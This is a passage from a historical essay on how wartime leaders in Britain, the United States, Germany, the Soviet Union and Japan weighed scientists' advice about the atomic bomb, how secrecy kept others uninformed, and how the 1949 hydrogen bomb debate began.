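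On 4 June 1942, Speer and several military commanders heard Heisenberg speak at Harnack House in Berlin. Speer (1970), in *Inside the Third Reich*, recalls that Heisenberg complained bitterly about the lack of money and materials and said that America probably had a head start. When Speer asked how to use nuclear physics to make atom bombs, Heisenberg replied that nothing in theory stood in the way, but that production would take at least two years even with maximum support. He also said that Europe's only cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, was in Paris. Speer offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg answered that the Germans lacked the experience and would have to start small.

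Speer then asked the physicists what they needed. A few weeks later they requested several hundred thousand marks, small amounts of steel and nickel, a bunker and some barracks. Speer writes that he was "rather put out" by such modest requests and suggested one or two million marks, but apparently they could not use more. When he asked again about deadlines, they told him a bomb would take three or four years. By the autumn he had abandoned the bomb project in favour of a reactor that might power submarines.

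Hitler had little to do with this decision. On 23 June Speer told him about the meeting, but only briefly, because he knew Hitler tended to make senseless demands in support of fantastic projects. Hitler heard a more enthusiastic account from his photographer, a friend of the post office minister, whose ministry had its own nuclear research. Speer says the idea of an atom bomb "quite obviously strained" Hitler's "intellectual capacity", and that Hitler called nuclear physics "Jewish physics" and joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Fission comes up only once in the 2,200 recorded points from Speer's conferences with Hitler.

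Speer published this account 28 years after the meeting, and it flatters him by presenting him as a generous minister held back by timid physicists and an amateurish Führer. Gitta Sereny's biography *Albert Speer: His Battle With Truth* (1995) identifies a false statement about his grandfather's career on the memoir's first page. The single entry in the conference record is easier to trust than Speer's opinion of Hitler's intellect, though there is only one entry partly because Speer chose to tell Hitler so little. The small request is also believable, since Popp and colleagues put the project's whole wartime budget at about 10 million marks. The "two years" is less certain. According to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*, the physicists told Speer that they could not build a bomb in less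 than three to five years with the resources they had. Speer's figure assumed maximum support, so the two estimates may not conflict.

Historians still argue about Heisenberg's motives. Gottstein, who is sympathetic to him, says Heisenberg was very happy with an outcome that spared him from choosing whether to join a large bomb project. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, summarises the view of the historian Mark Walker, who finds no conspiracy to keep the bomb from Hitler. Walker thinks officials and scientists alike believed it could not be ready before the end of a war they expected to win quickly. Speer, an architect by training, would have heard much the same advice whether or not the scientists were trying to keep the bomb from Hitler, and he had no way to tell which was true.

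The advice was also largely correct. Popp and colleagues compare Germany's resources with those the Americans used, and conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. By the end of the war, the American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using close to 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States, and Allied bombers could have reached its plants. It might have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun a large, coordinated effort by about the middle of 1940, two years before Speer asked his question.

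### The Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, experts were the first to reject a bomb. Two young physicists in Kharkiv, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, proposed one to the defence commissariat in October 1940. Their design used explosives to remove the barriers between separate portions of uranium. The commissariat's experts rejected the proposal in January 1941. Plokhy reports that in April the chemist Vitalii Khlopin, head of the Academy of Sciences' uranium commission, also rejected it, calling the practical use of atomic energy "a more or less distant aim". Germany invaded in June and the research stopped.

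In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow the summary of the MAUD report. Stalin's government had the findings that persuaded Churchill only weeks after he did, but took a year to order any research, partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted the intelligence. The Independent quotes him as once threatening, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar". *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's account of the historian David Holloway's findings, cites a KGB officer's recollection that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work that "had no future".

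*David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book, objects that Beria started the atomic espionage and, in early 1942, first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans. But Beria could collect reports and still distrust them. His suspicion was not foolish, because he could not check the physics, and a false story about a superweapon would have been an easy way to make an enemy waste resources.

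In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov pressed for work on a bomb, sending Igor Kurchatov, a leading nuclear physicist, pages of calculations on a fast-neutron chain reaction and a sketch of a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Flerov got no reply and wrote to Stalin, proposing a meeting on nuclear research. The letter's influence is hard to judge because spies' reports were also reaching the leadership that year.

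On 28 September 1942, with German troops in Stalingrad, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume work and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The order (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942) assigned the design of a centrifuge to Fritz Lange, the German émigré who had taught Maslov and Shpinel. Like Roosevelt's instructions to Bush a year earlier, it funded research to determine whether a bomb was feasible. The programme remained small, with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, according to Ord.

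Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear program, read the stolen documents and knew how far ahead the Americans were. In September 1944 he wrote to Beria that the Soviet position "remains completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, published by the Wilson Center). Carnegie Quarterly says Soviet leaders still felt no urgency, even after Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, reported that the United States planned to test a bomb in July 1945 and use one on Japan if the test succeeded.

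Hiroshima changed this within two weeks. On 20 August 1945, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to build the bomb as quickly as possible. "Ask for whatever you like", he told Kurchatov. In January 1946 Stalin wanted the work done "on a Russian scale" and saw no need to look for the cheapest methods, according to Kurchatov's notes of their talk, printed in Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). The first Soviet test took place in August 1949, and by 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project.

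Ord compares the earlier choice to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government could spend heavily and get nothing, either because the bomb proved impossible or because the money ran out first. The Hiroshima explosion proved that somebody had built one, so governments no longer had to trust a physicist or a spy on that point.

### Japan

Yoshio Nishina had built the first cyclotron outside the United States, but he did not lobby for a bomb. Plokhy traces the army's interest to a chance train journey in 1940, when Nishina talked about fission with Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda. Yasuda ordered a report from a subordinate, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, who concluded in October that Japan could find enough uranium at home and overseas. The army authorised a project under Nishina in April 1941. According to the Nuclear Museum, his team first concluded that a bomb was feasible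 in theory but not technically, though they carried on.

The navy worked separately from the army because the two services disliked each other. It convened a committee that included Nishina and met between July 1942 and March 1943. The members thought the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the United States nor Germany could finish one during the war. They estimated that Japan would need ten years, and disbanded. Another part of the navy approached Bunsaku Arakatsu, a physicist in Kyoto, who also doubted that a bomb could be ready in time. According to the Nuclear Museum, the navy replied that the bomb could be used in the next war.

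The experts were right about Japan. Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2007) reports that Japan obtained only about 500 kilograms of uranium during the war and spent about 1/400 as much as the Americans. It cites an estimate that a bomb takes more than 100 tons of uranium. Even Ord's figure of about 10 tonnes for the American uranium bomb is twenty times what Japan had. This shortage makes it hard to believe Suzuki's later claim, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Eyed Bomb, Favored Using It*, that with more money his team of 50 would have had a bomb within a year.

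The navy's committee soundly assessed whether Japan could build a bomb, but it was wrong to dismiss the possibility that Japan might face an American one. Both judgments came from the same people, and officers had no obvious reason to trust the second less.

### Advice or resources?

| Country | Main advisers | Their confidence | What they asked for | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | MAUD Committee, through Cherwell | Researchers ten to one in favour; Cherwell even odds or worse | Steps towards a £5 million plant | Churchill approved, August 1941 |
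| United States | Bush, with Compton's committee | As certain as any untried prediction could be | Research, then plants costing up to $100 million | Roosevelt approved research in October 1941 and construction in June 1942 |
| Germany | Heisenberg | Possible in theory, but years away | Several hundred thousand marks, some metals, a bunker | Speer funded a small project in June 1942 and dropped the bomb by autumn |
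| Soviet Union | Khlopin, then Flerov and Kurchatov | Khlopin thought it distant; the others thought it urgent | Renewed research, then a far larger effort | Stalin's government began small in September 1942; Stalin went all out in August 1945 |
| Japan | Nishina and the navy's committee | Possible in theory; ten years away for Japan | No large programme | The army authorised research in April 1941; the navy later backed a second project |

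The researchers' enthusiasm explains much of the difference. Programmes were large in Britain and America, where advisers were confident, and small in Germany and Japan, where they were cautious. The German minister even offered the physicists more than they would take. In the Soviet Union, Kurchatov was as convinced as anyone in Britain and had stolen American documents to support his case, but he still spent more than two years short of people and equipment. He had to persuade Beria, who suspected a trick, whereas the British and American enthusiasts had Cherwell and Bush, whose leaders trusted them, to make their case.

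Enthusiasm also depended on more than temperament, as the MAUD Committee's early scepticism suggests. Heisenberg might have asked for much more than a bunker if someone in Leipzig or Berlin had done the Frisch-Peierls calculation in 1940.

Industrial means and the state of the war largely explain who could finish a bomb by 1945. Britain had the most convinced scientists in the summer of 1941 but still had to move the work to America. Resources explain the decisions less well. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, roughly twice the cost of the American plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, at the 1940 exchange rate. The Soviet Union restarted its research during one of the worst periods of its war, and it was no richer when Stalin committed fully in August 1945 than it had been in July. Peace freed some resources, but the end of the war in Europe in May had not prompted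 a similar commitment.

Changes within one country are better evidence than differences between countries, because more stays the same. American industry was about as strong in May 1941, when Compton concluded in his first review that a bomb was years away, as in October, when Roosevelt told Bush to move fast. Between those dates, the British findings changed what Roosevelt's advisers believed. Stalin also changed course after he came to believe the bomb would work, though it took an explosion to convince him. Most likely, then, leaders committed themselves once they believed a bomb was feasible, and resources determined whether they could build one in time. The American evidence is weaker, because Roosevelt approved only research in October, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor before he approved construction.

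Five cases cannot show how much each cause contributed. The cases are not independent, since the British persuaded the Americans and the Soviet Union spied on both. The causes are also hard to separate. Hitler drove out many of the physicists who then did the crucial work abroad, which weakened the advice available to Germany and strengthened its enemies'. The Soviet evidence is also limited. Holloway warns that the most important archives were still closed to researchers when he wrote and that participants censored their own memoirs.

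These cases show that determined researchers don't always get their way. But they are weak evidence on whether leaders should trust such researchers, because all five governments were considering a weapon that turned out to work. In hindsight, this makes trusting the enthusiasts look wiser than anyone could have known in 1941.

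## Who understood the bomb before it was used?

By 1944 several officials close to Roosevelt and Churchill understood that the atomic bomb would change relations between the great powers. Ord's stronger claim, that its importance to world affairs "was known from the start", is fair for Frisch, Peierls and some of the administrators, but harder to support for the leaders who had to act on the knowledge. From 1942 to 1945 those leaders relied on scientists to build the bomb, but rejected or never received most of the advice about what it would mean.

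### Roosevelt's policy group

In October 1941 Roosevelt restricted policy on the bomb to himself and five others, and the working scientists were to stay out of it. The rule made some sense, since physicists have no special knowledge of how states behave, but it could work only if those six discussed policy.

The group seems to have done very little planning for control of the bomb after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Roosevelt and Bush discussed the subject "at some length" in October 1941, but there was no follow-up. The next month, Bush told the president that he would wait for instructions on the long-range questions. He was still waiting in December 1942, when his report to the group, *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), recommended that Roosevelt settle the postwar position "at the appropriate time".

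Roosevelt kept no diary and seldom explained himself. On Restricted Data: The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein finds very little evidence of what Roosevelt wanted the bomb for. In the June 1942 report that won Roosevelt's approval for production, Bush and Conant described the plants in great detail and estimated the bomb's force at several thousand tons of TNT, but did not say whether its purpose was to deter Germany, to strike first or to stage a demonstration. A year later Bush tried to explain to Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would change if the target were Japan instead of Germany, and noted afterwards that he did not think he had got the idea across.

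Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Army's bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, recalled much later that Roosevelt asked him in December 1944 whether a bomb might soon be ready for use against Germany. Groves told him that none would be ready before the summer. Groves's and Stimson's notes from the time mention only diplomacy, so the story depends on Groves's memory. Roosevelt was generally attentive. He followed the dealings with Britain closely, and his staff kept him informed about efforts to buy up the world's uranium.

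### Anderson and Bohr

John Anderson, the minister in charge of Britain's bomb work, was the first senior British politician to take up the question. He had negotiated the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without each other's consent.

That October, British intelligence smuggled the Danish physicist Niels Bohr off the Continent, and he and Anderson began to talk. In *Britain and Hiroshima*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans uses British government files to show that officials encouraged Bohr in the campaign that followed, coached him and decided when he should act, though most accounts present him as acting alone. In his first letter on the subject, sent to Anderson in February 1944, Bohr recalled that Anderson had confided his own concern when they last met, and said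 he had been thinking about the problem ever since.

Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* explains that he feared surprising an ally with it would destroy the trust needed to negotiate international control after the war. He did not think secrecy could last. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* summarises a July 1944 memorandum in which Bohr called for openness instead.

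On 21 March 1944, Anderson wrote to Churchill that the world would eventually have to choose between international control and an arms race with the Soviet Union that would start very soon. He was convinced that control was better. He asked Churchill to brief the War Cabinet, the three service ministers and the Chiefs of Staff, and to have the Foreign Secretary organise a committee to study the prospects. He also cautiously suggested inviting the Russians to help design the scheme. Cherwell supported all of it.

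Churchill turned Anderson down with little explanation beyond a question in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Anderson wanted people who knew about war and diplomacy to think about those subjects, which they could certainly have done. Churchill's question is reasonable, though, if it means that the Chiefs could not have judged the physics or built the plants any faster. Anderson tried again in April and got the same answer.

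His next idea was to send Bohr. Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister and a close friend of Churchill's, wrote a letter of support, as did Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society. Dale knew Bohr was a poor advocate. He warned Cherwell about Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness" and "inarticulate whisper", and meant to make Bohr write a short summary beforehand.

The meeting on 16 May lasted half an hour and went badly. Churchill kept interrupting Bohr to talk to Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked at the end if he could send a letter, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive one, "but not about politics". Bohr later said that Churchill had "scolded us like two schoolboys". Bohr wrote to him anyway six days after the meeting. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) is nominally a report on the scientific work in America, but Bohr included a warning about international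 competition over nuclear weapons.

Churchill seems to have objected to a physicist talking politics, but that cannot be the whole explanation. He had already refused to hear the same argument from Anderson, one of the country's most experienced administrators. He also refused to hear it from Cherwell, whose advice on both the physics and the politics of the bomb he had followed in 1941.

### The Hyde Park memorandum

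Anderson's group then tried to reach Churchill through Roosevelt. British officials advised Bohr throughout as he approached Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice he knew, who arranged for him to meet the president on 26 August 1944. Bohr came away believing that Roosevelt was sympathetic.

Three weeks later Churchill visited Roosevelt at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State. In *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), dated 18 September, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement on its control and use. They agreed that when a bomb was ready they might use it on Japan, though only after "mature consideration", and that they should tell the Japanese to expect more such attacks until they surrendered. They also agreed that Britain and the United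 States would go on collaborating after the war, and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Roosevelt showed this document to none of his advisers. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House without telling him the subject, and Bush found Cherwell already there. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes a president worried about how much Bohr knew and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush's summary of Bohr's ideas was badly garbled. He thought Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and then have Britain and America keep the peace with it, but Bohr mainly wanted to bring in the Soviet Union.

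Roosevelt then said he favoured complete exchange with the British after the war. Bush thought so close a partnership might wreck relations with Russia, but felt unable to say so in front of a British representative. Three days later he told Stimson he was "appalled", because the president seemed to have "thought the matter only part way through". He expected an Anglo-American monopoly to drive the Russians into their own secret effort, and perhaps to a clash in twenty years. According to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Stimson agreed that Roosevelt needed better advice, but doubted that anyone could hold his attention long enough to give it.

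Bush and Conant wrote an analysis for Stimson. They estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. To head off an arms race, they proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory, plant and military facility in the world. But the Department of Energy says that neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt.

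Nobody knows whether international control could have worked. Soviet agents had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, and Stalin might have built one whatever the Allies offered. Stimson himself had doubts by July 1945, when he asked whether any system of inspection could depend on a state run by secret police. A leader who had heard all this could sensibly have rejected Bohr's plan, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it before anyone had studied it for them. Roosevelt, who had deferred to Bush on whether the bomb would work, trusted his own judgment on the politics and settled on an alternative without asking his advisers.

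### Did Churchill know what he was refusing to discuss?

Under the Quebec Agreement, the United States needed British consent to use the bomb on Japan. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the joint atomic committee in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon want an answer. Anderson asked for Churchill's views on 2 May, and Churchill took until 21 May to send a short reply. Anderson drafted Wilson's instructions the same day. Churchill kept the draft for four weeks and made minor changes. On 1 July he initialled Wilson's request for final confirmation, and on 4 July Wilson gave Britain's consent.

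Hymans thinks the delay shows how little the decision interested Churchill. A simpler explanation for some of it is that Germany surrendered on 8 May, Churchill's coalition broke up two weeks later, and he spent June fighting a general election. But Hymans has other evidence, which he uses against two older accounts of Churchill's behaviour.

On 18 July, at the Potsdam conference of the Allied leaders, Churchill urged Truman to soften the surrender terms for Japan. This suggests that he thought he could influence the Americans, although the official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing held that Britain was too weak to do so and knew it. Churchill was also furious that Truman had delayed the conference until after the first test. His anger does not fit well with the argument of other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, that he wanted the bomb as a counter to the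 Soviet Union, because he should then have welcomed the delay.

The test took place on 16 July. When Truman described it to Churchill over lunch two days later, Churchill had already heard the news twice, and he moved on to Japan's surrender. On 22 July he read the full report. He at once dropped his objection to telling the Russians anything and wanted to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Alan Brooke, the head of the Army, wrote in his diary that Churchill stuck out his chin and talked about how "we can just blot out Moscow" and a list of other cities. Nearly all of Churchill's well-known remarks about the bomb's vast potential date from 22 July or later, and Britain had given its consent almost three weeks before that day.

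Hymans concludes that Churchill's view of the bomb had changed little since his 1941 minute, and that he valued the project for the partnership with the United States. He hoped to bind the two countries together for good, and a joint atomic project was a step towards that. "Our associations with the United States must be permanent", he wrote to Cherwell in May 1944. This would explain why he guarded the project so jealously from France and Russia and took so little interest in the bomb itself.

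Churchill's own writing is the main difficulty for this argument. His 1924 article about a bomb the size of an orange, which Ruane treats as a prediction of nuclear weapons, was titled "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" In a 1931 essay, "Fifty Years Hence", he called nuclear energy "incomparably greater" than the energy then in use and said that only the match was missing "to set the bonfire alight". Lindemann supplied the science for both, but Churchill chose the titles and the metaphors, and he plainly enjoyed the subject. After writing this way for twenty years, he is unlikely to have thought of the atomic bomb only as a better explosive.

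Churchill also made at least one fairly specific remark about the bomb's political uses. While pressing for a partnership before Quebec, he told Bush that if the two countries did not cooperate, the Germans or the Russians could get the bomb first and use it for "international blackmail". In March 1945 he drafted a note to Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, arguing against telling France or Russia anything, because even a six-month lead would matter in a "show-down with Russia". Hymans discounts the note because Churchill was angry with the French leader Charles de Gaulle when he wrote it, and left the strongest claims out of the version he sent. Hymans considers the other early references too vague to prove much, though the remark about blackmail does not seem vague.

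Ruane and Farmelo argue instead that Churchill had long known what nuclear energy might do but depended too heavily on one adviser, Cherwell. Churchill wrote in August 1945 that he would not have backed "a remote and speculative project" if Cherwell had not kept him well informed. This dependence explains Churchill's decisions in 1941, but not why he overruled Cherwell in 1944, after Cherwell had endorsed Anderson's memorandum and accompanied Bohr to the meeting.

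Hillsdale College finds some support for Hymans in Churchill's later shock at the hydrogen bomb. Churchill said it was as far from the atomic bomb as the atomic bomb was from the bow and arrow. But he might have been shocked by the hydrogen bomb even if he had fully understood the atomic bomb.

Hymans is probably right about Churchill's conduct but overstates his ignorance. Churchill knew roughly what an atomic bomb would do and that it would give power to whoever had it. But there is no sign that, before 22 July 1945, the bomb's importance had changed any decision he made, or that he had thought through what would happen once the Russians had it too. Anderson was offering him that analysis, but he did not want it.

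### The advice that reached Truman

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 without telling his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the bomb. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) notes that more than 100,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Truman's predecessor, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the policy group from the start, so Roosevelt had no rule against informing vice-presidents.

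Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on 25 April, less than two weeks after he took office. In a memorandum for the meeting, Stimson wrote that within four months the United States would probably have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", and that one bomb could destroy a whole city. He warned that other countries would eventually be able to build it and that civilisation might not survive. He recommended a committee to advise on what to do.

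The result was the Interim Committee, which Stimson opened in May by telling its members not to regard the bomb "as a new weapon merely". He called it a revolutionary change that might be "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". According to the Department of Energy, the government's advisers disagreed about what to do. Bush and Conant still favoured an international organisation and free exchange of information. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, which would give America a long advantage. James Byrnes, Truman's choice for secretary of state, wanted to press ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Russians more manageable.

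The committee mostly followed Byrnes. In June it also recommended that Truman tell the Russians about the bomb before using it, as Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and other scientists had urged. It added that he might then suggest talks on how to make the bomb "an aid to peace". This was a weaker version of what Bohr had proposed a year earlier. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusually destructive force, but he did not say it was atomic or suggest any talks.

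Scientists further from Washington had more trouble making themselves heard. In July 1944, those at the project's Chicago laboratory began planning for the postwar period and wrote a "Prospectus on Nucleonics", which, according to *The Manhattan Project*, called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear war. That September, Bush assured Roosevelt that a "somewhat disgruntled" group of physicists was under control and had lately shown no wish to take its ideas outside the project.

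In 1945 Leo Szilard and his colleague James Franck tried to warn the government that the secret of the bomb would not last and that many countries could make their own. According to the CERN Courier, these discussions led to a proposal to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, reported in June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

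Szilard then drew up a petition, which about seventy of the Chicago scientists signed in July. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published their terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Stimson and Truman were abroad or travelling for much of this time, and Truman apparently never saw the petition.

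Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist on the project, had refused to sign. In a letter of 2 July, which is among the documents Wellerstein has collected, Teller explained that he did not think it was his place to tell the military how to use the weapon. He also suspected that "actual combat use might even be the best thing", because it could convince people that another war would be fatal. He did feel entitled to push for an end to secrecy about the broad issues. If Truman had asked the physicists whether to use the bomb, he would have heard several answers. But nearly all of them agreed that the United States could not keep the bomb secret or remain the only country to have it, which conflicted with Groves's figure of twenty years.

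### What Truman thought he had decided

Wellerstein (2025) argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and that he misunderstood the one major decision he did make. Most accounts of Hiroshima try to explain why Truman chose to use it.

That decision concerned Kyoto, the old imperial capital, which military planners had put at the top of their target list. Stimson was determined to spare it and took the matter to Truman. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports Wellerstein's view that Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto, a city full of civilians, and Hiroshima, which he presented as a military target. Truman agreed with Stimson. Hiroshima had an important army headquarters, but it also had more than a quarter of a million people.

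Wellerstein's main evidence is Truman's Potsdam diary, in which Truman wrote that he and Stimson had agreed to aim at military objectives and servicemen, "not women and children", and called the target "a purely military one". Historians have known this passage for decades. Wellerstein says in an interview with Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he came to read it as Truman's honest understanding of the conversation about Kyoto. He then reviewed every recorded discussion Truman had about the bomb, without assuming that there had been unrecorded ones. He found no evidence from the time that Truman ever saw the final order for the attacks, which Stimson and Marshall approved.

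If this is right, Truman was not lying when he told the public that Hiroshima was a military base. Wellerstein argues that the second bomb, which fell on Nagasaki on 9 August, also surprised Truman. The next day Truman ordered that no more atomic attacks take place without his permission, and spoke of the horror of killing so many people. On this reading, he had let the project continue, which did not require his approval, and took charge only when he saw what the bombs had done.

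Two early reviewers, Ross and Lauder, accept this part of the book. Ross's reservations are about the later chapters. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, calls the argument about Kyoto and Hiroshima strong and compares it to what the political scientist Warner Schilling called deciding "without actually choosing". But this part of the book departs from what most historians have believed, and there are good reasons for caution.

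A missing document proves less here than it would elsewhere, because, as Smyth warns in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, people on the project often left the bomb out of their written records altogether for security reasons. Wellerstein accepts that the record is imperfect, but suspects that historians have filled the gaps with whatever made sense afterwards. Truman's diary can also be read less generously, as an attempt to reassure himself about something he half knew.

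Truman, too, had heard enough to know that the target would be a city. Stimson had told him in April that one bomb could destroy a city. In June, according to Stimson's diary, he told Truman he was worried that the Air Force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would not have a fair background to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. It is hard to see what they were discussing if not an undamaged city. Wellerstein could reply that the talk about Kyoto, seven weeks later, may have changed Truman's mind about what the target would be.

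Truman can hardly have expected only one attack, since his announcement on 6 August threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air". But he may well not have expected another atomic bomb three days later, on a date that the military chose without asking him. This narrower claim about the second bomb fits his order of 10 August well, since he would not have needed to reserve the decision to himself if he had been making it all along.

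### The people nobody told

Clement Attlee, deputy prime minister for most of the war, said he knew "absolutely nothing" about the bomb when he replaced Churchill midway through the Potsdam conference, eleven days before Hiroshima. Hymans cites the historian Peter Hennessy's finding that King George VI's private secretary, after a single briefing in February 1945, knew far more than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson. In mid-1944 Eden knew little about the bomb, although he would have had to conduct any negotiation over it. Louis Mountbatten, the Allied commander in South East Asia, complained to Truman at Potsdam that nobody had told him about it.

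The British Chiefs of Staff recommended the project in 1941, but after that they learned more about German atomic work than about their own side's. Hymans argues that they were silent in 1945 because they did not know enough to have an opinion. Official historians had taken their silence as a sign that they were content to leave the Pacific to the Americans. In Washington, Bush once asked Roosevelt whether to bring the secretary of the Navy into the discussions. Bush remembered that Roosevelt gave him a strange smile and said, "No, I guess not, not now."

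Most members of Congress voted money for the bomb without knowing it. The War Department put the money under ordinary-looking headings in the Army's budget, and in 1944 it told a few congressional leaders enough to get the funding approved. Some members noticed the enormous building sites and the growing sums marked "Manhattan". One was Truman, then a senator, whose committee investigated waste in war spending. When he asked about the sites in 1943, Stimson said he knew all about the matter personally. Truman let it drop, and he did not come as close to finding out again while he was vice-president.

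Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican, was more persistent. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that, according to his information, "Dr. Conant of Harvard and other scientists sold the idea to the President". He had heard that a barrel of the material would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year, which he thought far-fetched. He threatened to try to strike out the project's money and to make the rumours public unless Stimson told him the secret. Wellerstein reports that Stimson refused and that Engel eventually cooperated.

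Engel had described the project's origins fairly well. A few scientists had persuaded the president, and a congressman who heard only rumours had good reason to suspect a swindle. He was wrong about the bomb, however, and if he had won his fight he might have stopped it less than six months before it worked. Wellerstein says the project's leaders feared Congress for this reason. The Germans could probably not have stopped the American programme even if they had learned of it, but Congress could have stopped it by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate.

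There were also ordinary security reasons for the secrecy. As long as Germany might have been building a bomb, any hint that the Americans thought it possible could have encouraged the Germans to try harder. Britain and the United States also wanted to keep the Soviet Union from learning how to make one. Roosevelt had let the Army take over in 1942 only on condition of "absolute secrecy", and officials came to read this as an order to hide even that there was a secret. Groves enforced it through compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information needed for their own task, so that a spy in one part of the project would learn little about the rest.

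The secrecy policy kept the bomb out of the newspapers and apparently kept it from Germany and Japan, but it failed against the Soviet Union, which had sources inside Los Alamos. It also did not always work on people with scientific training. Seven Indian scientists who visited America in early 1945 asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers looked for the leak, the visitors said they had worked it out themselves.

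Szilard complained that compartmentalisation made the scientists' own work worse. Because they could not put collective recommendations on record, he thought, mistakes that competent people recognised at once went uncorrected for four to eight months. The damage to political judgement is harder to measure. Nobody asked the Foreign Office's specialists on Asia, the people in government who knew most about Japan, for their view before the attacks. Afterwards they said that the bombings had greatly harmed the prospects for the occupation of Japan, though they may have been mistaken, since the occupation went fairly well.

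Security can justify keeping the bomb's design from all these people, and perhaps keeping its existence from a congressman who threatened to publish. It is a much weaker reason for refusing Anderson in March 1944, because the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the Chiefs totalled fewer than twenty people, most of whom already knew the plans for the invasion of France.

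## Did expert oversight help in the hydrogen bomb decision?

By 1949 the United States had officials whose job was to judge nuclear weapons and who had the security clearance to do it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had taken control of the bomb from the Army and created three bodies with no wartime equivalent.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had five members, all civilians appointed by the president. It owned the laboratories and materials, and after consulting the Defense Department it normally decided for itself which weapons to develop. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer. The only scientist among the five was Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project.

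A General Advisory Committee of nine outsiders gave the Atomic Energy Commission scientific advice. The law limited this advice to "scientific and technical matters" (quoted in Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Conant and Fermi were members. Members could see the secret work but made no decisions, and they reported to the commission, not the president.

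The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each house, fully informed. In 1945 Stimson had refused to tell Representative Engel what the Manhattan Project money was for. Four years later, members of the Joint Committee toured Los Alamos and talked to the physicists. The committee could not order a weapon, but it could write laws, hold hearings and pressure a president. Its chairman was Senator Brien McMahon, and its staff director was William Borden, a young lawyer and former bomber pilot who had written a book predicting a surprise nuclear attack.

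### The campaign for the Super

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea of a fusion bomb since 1942, urged Los Alamos to speed up work on the weapon, which physicists called the Super. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner and former investment banker, sent his colleagues a memorandum on 5 October calling for an all-out effort. According to Time's *The Atom*, an account friendly to Strauss, he also asked for a special session of the General Advisory Committee. Ernest Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, also began pressing for the Super.

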